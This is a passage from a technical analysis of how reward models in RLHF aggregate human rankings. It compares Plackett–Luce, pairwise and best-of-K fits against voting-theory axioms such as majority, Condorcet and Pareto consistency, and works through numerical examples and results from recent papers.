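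Holý and Zouhar (2021), in *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*, give the gradient of the PL log-likelihood for one ranking. It is 1 minus the sum of the response's softmax probabilities over all picks up to and including its own. If all m responses have equal rewards, then m − k + 1 of them remain at pick k, and each has probability 1/(m − k + 1). A response in place r therefore contributes

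g(r) = 1 − [1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/(m − r + 1)].

Moving down from place r to place r + 1 adds one more term to the bracket, so the gap between the two places is

g(r) − g(r + 1) = 1/(m − r).

For the pairwise fit at equal rewards, each win adds a half and each loss subtracts a half. An item ranked one place lower has one fewer win and one more loss, so the gap between adjacent places is always 1.

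| Place, out of four | PL score | Gap to the next place | Pairwise score | Gap to the next place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.08 | 1.00 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.08 | – | −1.5 | – |

In a list of four, falling from third place to last counts against a response three times as much as falling from first to second. In a list of nine, falling from eighth place to last counts eight times as much as falling from first to second.

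These scores determine the fitted order when the votes are spread almost evenly over all possible rankings. Near equal rewards, the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic, and its slope for each response is that response's total score over all voters. With votes this evenly spread, its curvature is nearly the same for every response. The maximum therefore lies in the direction of the slope, and the fitted rewards are roughly proportional to the scores. Here the PL fit is a positional scoring rule, which gives each place a fixed number of points. With three responses, the points are equivalent to 3, 2 and 0, whereas Borda gives 2, 1 and 0.

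Profiles A, B and C contain only two of the six possible rankings, so they are far from this regime and the approximation gives only rough thresholds for them. With points of 3, 2 and 0, the approximate threshold for a majority is 75% in the pattern of A (the exact PL threshold is 69%) and 60% in the pattern of B (the exact threshold is 55%). The approximate and exact thresholds are both above two thirds for A and below two thirds for B.

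#### Voters who cancel out can still change the order

An odd consequence of the gap between 69% and 75% is that adding voters who favour nobody can reverse the PL fit's order of x and y. Suppose 18 voters rank x–y–z and 7 rank y–z–x. The majority is large enough for the PL fit to put x first, with a weight of 0.487 to y's 0.416. If we add 60 voters, ten for each of the six possible rankings, the fit to all 85 puts y ahead of x, by 0.377 to 0.374.

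The added voters change no majority and no difference between Borda scores, so the pairwise fit still puts x first. They affect the PL fit because they bring the rewards closer together, and a last place counts against an alternative relatively more when rewards are close.

Noothigattu and colleagues call a rule separable if, whenever it ranks a above b on two datasets, it also does so on the combined dataset. They prove that the BT fit is not separable on general pairwise data, where two groups may have compared different pairs. When all voters give complete rankings, the BT fit is separable because it ranks by Borda score, and Borda scores sum across groups. The PL fit is not separable even then. If we add one more x–y–z voter to a large enough balanced group, x leads in both groups but trails in the combined dataset.

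#### A response that loses every contest can come first

With complete rankings, the pairwise fit cannot rank a Condorcet loser first. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses every head-to-head majority vote, so it wins fewer than half of its comparisons and has a below-average Borda score. Similarly, a Condorcet winner's Borda score is above average, so the fit cannot rank it last.

The PL fit offers neither guarantee. If 10 voters rank a–b–c, 10 rank c–b–a and one ranks a–c–b, response b loses to both a and c by 11 to 10. The PL fit still puts b first, with a weight of 0.39 against 0.31 for a and 0.30 for c, because only one voter ranks it last. The pairwise fit puts b last, with 20 pairwise wins against 22 for a and 21 for c.

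A Condorcet winner can also come last in the PL fit. Suppose the voters are evenly divided among a–b–c, a–c–b, b–c–a and c–b–a, so that half rank a first and half rank it last. Every pairwise contest is tied, but the PL fit gives a a weight of 0.28 and the other two 0.36 each. Adding one a–b–c voter makes a the Condorcet winner, and if the population is large enough, a still has the lowest weight.

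These margins are very narrow, and an 11–10 vote is arguably a tie in practice. To see how often the fits depart from majorities when the data have no special pattern, suppose that a very large number of voters each pick one of the six rankings at random. When a Condorcet winner exists, the pairwise fit puts it first about 90% of the time and the PL fit about 87%. We calculated the second figure from the points of 3, 2 and 0, using a normal approximation.

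### What the theorems about majorities cover

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood violates PMC for every random utility model in which the chance of winning is a strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable function of the reward difference. The BT and Thurstone–Mosteller models both meet these conditions.

In their main example, a beats each of b and c by 3 to 2. If b beats c only narrowly, the fit returns the majority ranking a–b–c. Because the model gives each response a single number, each further win of b over c also raises b's reward relative to a's. With enough such wins, b overtakes a, although the vote between a and b has not changed. With the Thurstone–Mosteller model, this happens when b beats c by about 4 to 1.

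The theorem concerns datasets of pairwise comparisons, so it applies to the PL model only when every list has two responses. Profiles A and C show that the fit fails on longer lists.

#### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if its reward model violates almost every majority axiom. They answer that developers rarely pay two people to label the same comparison. They therefore assume that exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses. Different pairs may have different labelers, and the labels may contain cycles. They prove that, under this assumption, the BT fit satisfies PMC and ranks a Condorcet winner first if one exists.

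The proof follows the Borda argument. Every pair has one comparison, so the fit orders responses by their number of wins. That single comparison also decides the pair's majority, so the response with the most wins also wins the most majority contests.

The proof has a gap. It sets the derivatives of the likelihood to zero, which requires a finite maximum. But under the one-label assumption, a Condorcet winner never loses a comparison, so its reward grows without limit and no dataset the theorem covers has a finite maximum. A developer can easily close the gap by adding a small penalty on squared rewards, which preserves the order.

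We have a more serious doubt about what the theorem explains, because it protects the majority in the labels, which may be a poor guide to the majority in the population when each pair has only one label. Suppose we draw one voter at random from profile C for each pair. The label favours x over y with probability 60%, x over z with probability 60%, and y over z always. The three labels reproduce the population's majority ranking 36% of the time. They form a cycle 24% of the time, making all three rewards equal, and y comes first the remaining 40% of the time.

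Reward models also share parameters across prompts. If many prompts offer the same kind of choice among x, y and z, the model is trained on all of these labels together, in proportions close to those of profile C. The fit averages them and puts y first. One label per pair therefore makes the fit agree with the majority only if the model can fit each prompt separately, and a model that did so would not generalise. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a result of limited labelling budgets.

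#### Replacing votes with majority labels

For data with several labelers per pair, they propose fitting BT to majority labels, which yields the Copeland rule, as noted earlier. The objective is:

minimise − Σ 1[a majority prefers a to b] · log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs.

The indicator is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The fit returns the majority ranking on all three profiles. Xiao and colleagues prove that, on complete rankings, it satisfies PO, majority consistency, PMC and Condorcet consistency. (For PO, their proof shows only that the unanimously preferred response never comes lower. Counting its direct win over the other response makes the inequality strict.)

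They say the main drawback is that the objective needs many more labelers. They don't estimate how many, but profile C gives an idea. If three randomly drawn voters judge the pair x and y, their majority favours x 65% of the time. This rises to 68% with five voters and 85% with 25. The ordinary fits tend to override narrow majorities, which also take the most labelers to detect.

#### Neither result gives a listwise method

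Both results rely on observed wins equaling expected wins, which does not hold for the PL fit. The natural counterpart of the one-label condition is a single ranked list per prompt. With a small penalty, both fits then reproduce that list, and there is no meaningful majority because only one voter ranked the items. If two voters rank the same items, every pair of those items has two labels and the condition fails.

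The majority-vote objective only partly carries over to PL. If the majority preferences form a ranking, a developer could fit PL to that ranking as if a single voter had supplied it. The fit would return the same ranking, but the developer would first have to split all the original lists into pairs to find it. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, there is no such ranking to fit, whereas the Copeland rule still gives an answer.

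Cycles become common when there are many responses. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with only three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* instead attributes the increase in cycles to a growing pool of annotators, which cannot be right when the number of responses is fixed. With three responses and random rankings, the probability never exceeds about 9%, however many people vote. PMC therefore constrains the ranking of short lists but often has no effect on long ones.

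*Differential Voting* (2026) generalises designing a loss for a chosen voting rule. It constructs differentiable pairwise losses whose optimum, given unlimited data, matches that of a classical rule or the best ranking the reward model can express. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* favours this approach because it makes the normative choice explicit. We agree that this is an advantage over choosing the PL loss for statistical reasons and accepting its treatment of last places as a side effect. But these losses also take pairs as input, so a developer who wants to keep whole rankings cannot use them directly.

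### Should a narrow majority prevail?

So far we have counted every departure from a majority as a failure. Maura-Rivero and colleagues hold this view and argue that in their example a language model should answer blue, the majority's favourite.

Noothigattu and colleagues are more relaxed about violations of PMC. They describe them as a trade-off in which the fit preserves a strong preference even if this means overriding the majority on another pair, and they do not regard their counterexamples as pathological. In their main example, the fit overrides the 3–2 vote for a over b to preserve the 10–1 vote for b over c.

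Here "strong" refers to how many people agree, not how much they care. Suppose the voters in profile C have utilities between 0 and 1. If the x–y–z voters assign 1, 0.9 and 0 to x, y and z, and the y–z–x voters assign 0, 1 and 0.5, the average utility is 0.60 for x and 0.94 for y, so overriding the majority is clearly better for the group. But if the first group assigns 1, 0.1 and 0 and the second assigns 0.8, 1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.92 for x and 0.46 for y, and overriding the majority halves the average utility. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only these rankings cannot distinguish them.

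#### Noisy voters reveal something about intensity

The argument changes if voters are noisy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers a to b with probability σ(κ(u(a) − u(b))). A large κ means little noise, so a user who strongly prefers a will almost always choose it, but one who barely prefers a will still often choose b. The paper's results also cover users who give whole rankings, each generated by that user's own PL model.

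With κ = 5 and the first set of utilities for profile C, members of the x–y–z group rank x above y only 62% of the time, because they prefer x by just 0.1. The other group almost never ranks x above y. Overall, 38% of voters rank x above y, so the majority now favours y, which also has the higher average utility. With the second set of utilities, about 70% rank x above y. In both cases, noise has moved the vote toward the option with the higher average utility, and a rule that follows majorities benefits from this as much as Borda does.

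Gölz and colleagues measure a rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility available and the average utility of the rule's choice, as the number of voters grows. A distortion of 5 means the choice always achieves at least a fifth of the highest average utility. They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below (κ/2) · (1 + exp(−κ))/(1 − exp(−κ)), and that the maximal lottery attains this bound.

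Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, extend the comparison to voters who submit PL rankings. They prove the same upper bound for Borda and Copeland, which is twice the maximal lottery's, and it does not depend on the number of candidates. The bounds for κ = 5 are:

| Rule | Distortion at κ = 5 |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 2.5 |
| Borda | at most 5.1 |
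| Copeland | at most 5.1 |
| Plurality, 100 candidates | can come arbitrarily close to 49, or exceed it |

For large κ, the worst cases of Borda and Copeland both come close to their common bound, and Alipour and Goyal conclude that neither dominates the other. A developer choosing between the Copeland objective, which satisfies PMC, and the pairwise fit, which can depart from majorities, therefore gets no better guarantee on worst-case welfare from either one.

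#### What this implies for the PL fit

Neither paper analyses the rule that fits one PL model to everybody's rankings, but we can derive its ordering when κ is small. Voters are then very noisy, so each voter's rankings are nearly uniform, and a response's expected score is proportional to its utility minus that voter's mean utility. When we sum the scores over voters, the means shift every response's total equally, so both fits order responses by average utility.

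For larger κ we know of no guarantee for the PL fit, and one of Alipour and Goyal's results gives some cause for concern. Under Plurality Veto, each voter gives a token to their favourite candidate, and voters then take turns removing tokens from the candidates they rank lowest. The rule's distortion grows at least logarithmically with the number of candidates, which Alipour and Goyal attribute partly to its extreme penalty for last-place rankings. Their proof does not apply to the PL fit, which penalises last places less drastically and uses the rest of the ranking. But a developer should not assume that Borda's guarantee applies to the PL fit either.

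Worst-case ratios are also a rough measure. As Alipour and Goyal point out, the votes depend on differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of utilities. If we add the same positive constant to all utilities, the votes stay the same and the distortion falls.

The guarantee for Borda also assumes that the developer deploys the winner, but RLHF limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that under such a limit the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in κ, and that if the pairs shown to users are not drawn independently, no function of κ bounds the distortion. Alipour and Goyal explain that, in the bad cases, a response's Borda score comes mostly from comparisons with responses that the starting model rarely produces, so it is a poor measure of how the response compares with its realistic competitors. Under the same limit, the maximal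 lottery keeps its bound of about κ/2. The welfare argument for overriding majorities is therefore weakest in the setting where developers use reward models.

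## Recording only the favourite of K responses

Many records of human judgment contain only a favourite. For example, a language model may suggest several replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one of them. If the PL model is true, recording only the favourite loses little information about the rewards. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, prove that for a fixed K, favourites alone recover the rewards with an error of the same order as full rankings. They add that a full ranking may be less reliable than the top pick, because people find it hard to rank several items.

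When voters disagree, fitting the PL model to full rankings leads to a different voting rule from fitting it to only the favourite of K responses. Last places count heavily against a response in the full-ranking fit, whereas high places count in its favour in the best-of-K fit, increasingly so as K grows.

### From wins to rewards

Let n voters each rank m responses, with free rewards, and let every voter see every set of K responses. From each set, a voter picks the response that stands highest in their own ranking. The best-of-K fit maximises the likelihood of these picks. As before, the log-likelihood is concave, and setting its derivatives to zero gives, for every response a,

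wins(a) = n · Σ w(a)/W(S), summed over all sets S that contain a.

Here wins(a) is the number of times voters picked response a across all sets, and W(S) is the total weight of the responses in S. The right side is a's expected number of wins under the fitted model.

Suppose the fit gives a more weight than b. We can compare their expected wins in two steps:

- In a set that contains both, the denominators are equal, so a has the larger share.
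- For each set that contains a but not b, there is a matching set with b in a's place. If the other responses in the set have total weight T, a's share is w(a)/(w(a) + T), which is larger than w(b)/(w(b) + T).

So a has more expected wins than b, and therefore more observed wins. If their weights are equal, so are their wins. This means the fit orders responses by their number of wins. A small penalty on squared rewards preserves this order, as it does for pairs.

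Nguyen (2022) proves this result in *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* for sets drawn uniformly at random, in the limit of unlimited data, and notes that the picks need not come from a PL model. Nguyen calls the counting procedure choice-based Borda count. On picks generated from real rankings, including the sushi survey and three Irish elections, counting wins and maximising the likelihood identified the top items about equally often once there was enough data, but counting was several orders of magnitude faster. A developer who needs only the order of the responses can therefore count wins instead of fitting a model.

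### A family of rules from Borda to plurality

A response in place r of a voter's ranking wins a set if the other K − 1 members all come from the m − r responses below it. It therefore wins C(m − r, K − 1) sets, where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. This number depends only on the place, so the best-of-K fit is a positional scoring rule. With five responses, the points are:

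| Place | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is Borda at K = 2 and plurality at K = m. A second place is worth (m − K)/(m − 1) of a first place, so here, where m = 5, its value falls from 75% at K = 2 to 50%, 25% and then 0% at K = 5.

For K = 3, the gaps in points between neighbouring places, from top to bottom, are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the rule distinguishes most sharply at the top. The PL fit near equal rewards has gaps of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so it distinguishes most sharply at the bottom. Borda lies between the two, with equal gaps. The best-of-K points also apply to every profile, whereas the PL points are only an approximation for nearly even votes. Adding a balanced group of voters therefore never changes the best-of-K order, though it could reverse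 the PL order.

The profile from the start, in which two voters rank a–b–c–d and one ranks b–c–d–a, gives these weights:

| K | a | b | c | d | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.03 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0 | a, b, c, d |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | a, b, then c and d tied |

The last row agrees with position-1 breaking. The middle row reproduces the majority ranking, but the pairwise fit and the full-ranking PL fit do not.

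A developer who already has complete rankings can work out the picks for any K without asking the annotators anything more. The developer can therefore choose K after collecting the rankings, as part of deciding how to aggregate them.

### How longer lists protect a majority's favourite

Suppose a share s of the voters rank a first. The worst case for a is that everyone else ranks it last, and that a single rival b comes second among a's supporters and first among the others. If a first place is worth one point, a has s points per voter and b has s(m − K)/(m − 1) + (1 − s). Response a wins if

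s > (m − 1)/(m + K − 2).

Any larger share guarantees a the top reward, and at any smaller share the worst case puts b ahead. With ten responses, the thresholds are:

| K | Share that guarantees the top reward | Sets per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 45 |
| 4 | 75% | 210 |
| 7 | 60% | 120 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 |

*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) gives a condition of this kind for monotonic scoring rules in general. Only plurality reaches 50%, because if a second place earns more points than a last place, a rival can collect points from *a*'s own supporters.

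To protect every two-thirds majority, K must exceed (m + 1)/2, so each list must contain more than half of all the responses. That is practical for a pool of six responses but not for a hundred.

With four responses, the threshold is 75% at K = 2, 60% at K = 3 and 50% at K = 4. The full-ranking PL fit needs at least 78.5%, so a developer who fits PL to full rankings protects the majority's favourite less well than one who records only the first choice.

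### What the protection costs

A Condorcet winner without a majority of first places gets no such guarantee, and no positional scoring rule always elects one. The following 17 voters show this for three responses:

- 6 voters rank a–b–c.
- 4 voters rank b–a–c.
- 4 voters rank b–c–a.
- 3 voters rank c–a–b.

Response a beats b by 9 to 8 and c by 10 to 7, so it is the Condorcet winner. But b has eight first places to a's six, and 14 places in the top two to a's 13. So every rule that gives points by place, with first place worth more than last, ranks b above a. Adding more responses at the bottom of every ranking changes none of this, so the example covers every m and K. The full-ranking PL fit also puts b first here.

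Raising K usually makes this problem worse. When very many voters rank three responses at random and a Condorcet winner exists, the best-of-three fit puts it first about 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the pairwise fit and 87% for the full-ranking PL fit. Plurality always puts a response first if it is the favourite of more than half the voters, but it ignores how voters rank the responses below their favourite.

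Recording only the favourite also weakens Pareto optimality. If every voter ranks a above b, a wins at least as often as b with each voter, so the fit never scores b above a. But a response can win a set of K only if the voter ranks it in the top m − K + 1 places. If no voter places a that high, neither response ever wins and the fit ties them. In the earlier four-response profile, all three voters rank c above d, yet the best-of-four fit ties them because neither is anyone's favourite. Such ties matter little if training pushes the model towards the top response, but they matter more if the starting model mostly produces responses that are nobody's favourite, because the reward then doesn't favour the better ones among them.

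### Near-duplicates split the vote

Samples from one language model often say the same thing in different words, so they are not always the distinct options we have assumed so far. This repetition badly affects records of only the favourite response.

The cause is Luce's choice axiom, also known as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which fixes the odds between two responses whatever else is in the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet: dog, cat and feline. If half of all people prefer dogs, "dog" should still get half of the picks after "feline" is added to the list. A model with IIA that gives all three answers equal rewards predicts that "dog" will get only a third.

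Now suppose 40% of voters rank dog first and 60% rank it last, with each group split evenly over which cat answer is better. Best-of-three gives dog a weight of 0.4 and each cat answer 0.3, so dog comes first even though most voters rank it last. In the pairwise fit, dog loses to each cat answer by 40 to 60, so it gets two thirds of each cat answer's weight. The ratio would be the same with only one cat answer.

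The full-ranking PL fit errs in the other direction. If each cat answer has weight c, dog has 1 − 2c, and the maximum condition for dog is

0.4/(1 − 2c) = 1 + 0.6/(1 − c).

The solution is c = 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for dog, half the weight of each cat answer. Dog's supporters still put it first, but everyone else now passes it over twice. More copies widen the difference:

| Cat answers, all shown together | Dog's weight relative to each, pairwise fit | Favourite only | Full-ranking PL fit |
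|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.41 |

The pairwise fit is unaffected only because voters are evenly split between the copies. In profile C from the previous section, 15 voters rank x–y–z and 10 rank y–z–x. No voter places x between y and z, so we can read z as a slightly worse copy of y. Without z, x beats y by 15 to 10 and every fit puts x first. With z included, the pairwise fit and the full-ranking PL fit both put y first, because every voter ranks y above z. Best-of-three still puts x first, since nobody picks z. So a copy can hurt its original under one record and help it under another, depending on whether voters agree about which version is better.

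### A reward for what the model seldom says

Xu and colleagues go on to ask what happens when the language model itself supplies the lists. They assume two types of message and two types of people, each of whom likes one type and is indifferent between messages within it. The reward model can learn only one reward per type. Let p be the share of people who like type 1, and let q be the probability that the model generates a type 1 message. They prove that with K of at least 3, the fit favours type 2 in the limit of unlimited data if

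p < (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K).

The right side is type 1's average share of the places in lists that contain both types. A type gets the lower reward if its share of the picks is smaller than its share of the places. For K = 2, every mixed list has one response of each type, so the type that the majority prefers gets the higher reward. With longer lists, the reward for what most people want is lower the more often the model already produces it, which is the perverse incentive in the paper's subtitle.

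In the simulation, 60% of people like type 1 and the starting model produces it 80% of the time. Training on pairs produced models that consistently generate type 1, while training on larger sets produced models that consistently generate type 2. The formula gives a threshold of exactly 60% for sets of three and 66% for sets of four.

The complete switch depends on their training objective, which multiplies the reward by the number of recorded picks. As data accumulates, the penalty for drifting from the starting model becomes negligible by comparison, and even a small difference in reward decides the outcome. With a fixed penalty, the effect can be mild. If a model starts with 80% cat answers and trains on the rewards from the best-of-three example with β = 1, it ends with 75%.

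The incentive also weakens if the developer keeps collecting new lists from the updated model. As type 1 becomes rarer, its share of the places falls and its reward recovers. If each update is small, we expect the mix to settle where the two sides of the inequality are equal. With p = 60%, type 1 would then make up 80% of responses for lists of three, 68% for lists of four and close to 60% for very long lists. Some developers might even prefer a mix that follows the division of opinion, but the loss would produce it only by accident.

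Xu and colleagues also tested trained reward models, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered it briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. One training set contained pairs of answers, one from each model, and the other contained lists of four answers, three of them from GPT-4. Each set had 800 queries, and the annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both.

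The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the annotators on about 70% of test pairs and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The one trained on lists of four agreed on fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher. Simple counting predicts this reversal, because in the lists of four the GPT-3.5 answer got about 30% of the picks and each GPT-4 answer got about 23%. The experiment used a single prompt and a deliberately lopsided list, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs in practice.

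(The paper's own explanation contains a slip. It considers an annotator who picks a concise answer over one informative answer 40% of the time, and says that under IIA this should rise to two thirds when there are three informative answers. It should fall to 2/11, or 18%. The fit raises the concise answer's reward because the annotator still picks it 40% of the time.)

As a possible remedy, they suggest converting each pick from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have other flaws. The conversion doesn't help when only favourites are recorded, because it is then position-1 breaking, which gives the same weights as the best-of-K fit when everyone sees the same list. Dog therefore still comes first in the pet example. The conversion works there only if the annotators ranked the whole list, because we then know that cat lovers also prefer the second cat answer to dog.

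### Reweighting against duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a way to repair the pairwise fit. They call a method robust to approximate clones if the fitted rewards change by as little as we like when we add a response close enough to an existing one. They require this only when the data match the population's true win rates, and they assume that people's rewards change gradually as responses change.

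The ordinary pairwise fit fails this test. In one example, a usually beats b, b usually beats c, and c beats a slightly more often than not. With these three responses, a has the highest Borda score. Adding an exact copy of c puts b first, because b's good record and a's poor record against c now both count twice.

Procaccia and colleagues address this by weighting responses by their coverage. A response's coverage is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They multiply the loss for each comparison by the coverage of both responses, and the penalty on each squared reward by that response's coverage. If a near-copy is added, it and the original divide the original's coverage between them, and little else changes. They prove that the reweighted fit is robust to approximate clones. The fit orders responses by their average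 win rate, weighted by the coverage of their opponents.

They illustrate the method with descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotators who care to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-duplicates, the ordinary fit ranked art highest instead of romance, while the reweighted rewards stayed roughly the same. They caution that the study does not show how common the problem is.

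We see two limits to the guarantee. Coverage depends on the embedding and on which space of responses the developer chooses, so an odd response far from all the others can get a lot of influence. The proof also assumes that annotators choose between near-copies almost at random. In profile C, however, everyone prefers y to z. If x has coverage of one half and y and z have a quarter each, y's weighted win rate is 57.5% and x's is 55%, so y still comes first.

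#### Extending the repair to lists

Neither paper gives a method for lists. One natural extension is to multiply each response's weight by its coverage inside the PL formula, so that two copies count as one response. This works in the pet example when only favourites are recorded. With coverage of one half for dog and a quarter for each cat answer, dog correctly gets two thirds of the weight of each cat answer. With whole rankings, the same correction makes the result worse, because the uncorrected PL fit already gives dog only half the weight of each cat answer and the correction reduces this to a quarter. A correction for lists therefore has to depend on whether the records contain only favourites or whole rankings.

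A cruder approach works for both kinds. The developer groups near-duplicates, keeps only the highest-placed member of each group in every ranking, and gives each group one reward. In the pet example this leaves 60% for cat and 40% for dog, and in profile C it leaves 15 votes for x and 10 for y, whichever fit the developer uses. Procaccia and colleagues suggest a similar grouping, but their aim is to collect more comparisons per option.

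Grouping ignores preferences within a group, so in profile C it ties y and z although all 25 voters prefer y. It also needs a cutoff for how similar two responses must be to share a group, and rewards can jump when a response crosses that cutoff. Procaccia and colleagues point out that merging duplicates beforehand cannot make the ordinary fit robust to approximate duplicates. Developers who have not yet collected their data can avoid much of the problem by leaving near-duplicates out of the lists they show.

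## Linear rewards: both fits can overrule a unanimous preference

With free rewards and complete rankings, both fits satisfy PO because the derivative for each response's reward is zero at the maximum. In a linear reward model, only the derivative for each parameter must be zero, and each parameter affects the rewards of many responses. One response's reward can therefore be too low at the maximum if raising it would worsen the fit for other responses as much as it improves the fit for that one.

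### The theorem for pairwise losses

Ge and colleagues study every rule that chooses the parameter vector θ to minimise

Σ n(a, b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), summed over all ordered pairs,

where ℓ is a loss function that is never negative. Choosing ℓ(x) = log(1 + exp(x)) gives the pairwise fit. They prove that such a rule violates both PO and PMC on some profile if ℓ falls below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. The logistic, exponential and hinge losses all qualify. The first condition excludes losses that are smallest when every response has the same reward.

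Each voter in the counterexample ranks by a linear reward, so each voter's parameter respects all the unanimous preferences. The linear model could therefore have represented them all.

The proof starts with three responses that have features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority ranks a–b–c and everyone else ranks c–b–a. The best parameter for the pairwise fit is (t, 0) for some positive t. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. The copies a′ and b′ lie a small distance ε to the left of their originals, and c′ lies at (−ε, δε), where δ is a positive constant. The majority now ranks a–a′–b–b′–c′–c and the minority ranks c′–c–b′–b–a′–a, so everyone prefers c′ to c.

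If ε is zero, a copy has the same reward as its original whatever θ is. Each of the old comparisons then appears four times, and the three comparisons between an original and its copy add ℓ(0) each to the loss. The new loss is four times the old one plus a constant, so the best parameter is still (t, 0). By continuity, it stays close to (t, 0) when ε is slightly above zero. But at (t, 0) the reward of c′ is −tε, which is below c's reward of 0. Getting the unanimous pair wrong adds almost nothing to the loss, while the disputed comparisons between distant responses add a lot and therefore determine θ. PMC fails as well, because a linear reward can express the majority's ranking.

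(The paper names (1, 1) as the majority's parameter and takes δ below 1, which would put c′ below c for those voters. The parameter (1, s) with s above 1/δ gives the intended ranking, so the theorem stands.)

### Why the proof does not cover whole rankings

The PL loss is not a sum of losses over pairs when a list has three or more responses, because each stage contains the logarithm of a sum over all remaining responses. So the theorem does not formally apply to the full-ranking PL fit.

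The step that adds copies also fails under PL. Take a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0), with two voters who rank a–b–c and one who ranks c–b–a. The PL likelihood is highest at about θ = (1.19, 0.94). Adding an exact copy of every response and extending the rankings as above moves this maximum to about (1.43, 1.15) but leaves the pairwise maximum unchanged. Under PL, each copy adds its weight to the denominators, which changes the proportions in which the disputed comparisons enter the likelihood.

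This leaves open whether the PL fit is any safer. One example is enough to show that it can fail too.

### Four responses and three voters

We keep a, b and c where they are and add c′ = (0.04, −0.10), a near-copy of c. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also use four responses to simplify the original construction. Three responses would be too few in two dimensions because, unless they lie on one line, a linear reward can give them any differences in reward, and the proof for free rewards applies.

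- Two voters have parameter (3, 1). Their rewards are 3 for a, 1 for b, 0.02 for c′ and 0 for c, so they rank a–b–c′–c.
- One voter has parameter (−2, −1). The rewards are 0.02 for c′, 0 for c, −1 for b and −2 for a, so this voter ranks c′–c–b–a.

All three prefer c′ to c. The PL likelihood is highest at θ = (0.845, 0.747), where c′ gets reward 0.04 · 0.845 − 0.10 · 0.747 = −0.041 and c gets 0. The pairwise likelihood is highest at (0.877, 0.449), where c′ gets −0.010. Both fits return a–b–c–c′, which violates PO. It also violates PMC, because a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking, a–b–c′–c.

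To check that these are the maxima, we can compute the pull on each response, which is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to its reward, as if that reward could vary independently of the others. At the PL maximum, the exponentials of the rewards are 2.328 for a, 2.111 for b, 0.960 for c′ and 1 for c, which sum to 6.399.

Two voters pick a first, and each contributes 1 − 2.328/6.399 = 0.636 to the pull on a. The third voter passes over a at three stages, where a's probabilities of being chosen are 0.364, 0.428 and 0.524, and so contributes −1.316. The total pull on a is 1.272 − 1.316 = −0.044. The other entries are computed in the same way.

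| Response | Reward, PL fit | Pull, PL fit | Reward, pairwise fit | Pull, pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.845 | −0.044 | 0.877 | −0.059 |
| b | 0.747 | +0.110 | 0.449 | +0.147 |
| c′ | −0.041 | +1.099 | −0.010 | +1.470 |
| c | 0 | −1.165 | 0 | −1.558 |

If each reward could be set freely, every pull would have to be zero at the maximum. Here the fit can change only the two entries of θ, so only the derivatives with respect to those entries must be zero. Each derivative is found by multiplying every pull by the matching feature and adding the results. For PL, the derivatives are −0.044 + 0.04 · 1.099 = 0 for the first entry and 0.110 − 0.10 · 1.099 = 0 for the second. For the pairwise fit, they are −0.059 + 0.04 · 1.470 = 0 and 0.147 − 0.10 · 1.470 = 0. Both log-likelihoods are concave, so these values of θ maximize them.

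The rankings pull the reward of c′ upwards, and they pull harder on it than on a or b. But the features of c′ are so small that this pull is divided by 10 or more when it reaches θ, and small pulls on a and b are enough to balance it. If rewards were free instead of linear in the features, the same rankings would put c′ above c by about 1.1 in the pairwise fit and 1.2 in the PL fit.

#### The fitted parameter leaves the voters' cone

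The cone of the voters' parameters consists of all weighted sums of those parameters with nonnegative weights. If θ is a nonzero vector in this cone, it cannot reverse a preference between two responses that all the voters share. If θ lies outside the cone, then by Farkas's lemma there is some difference in features that every voter likes and θ penalises.

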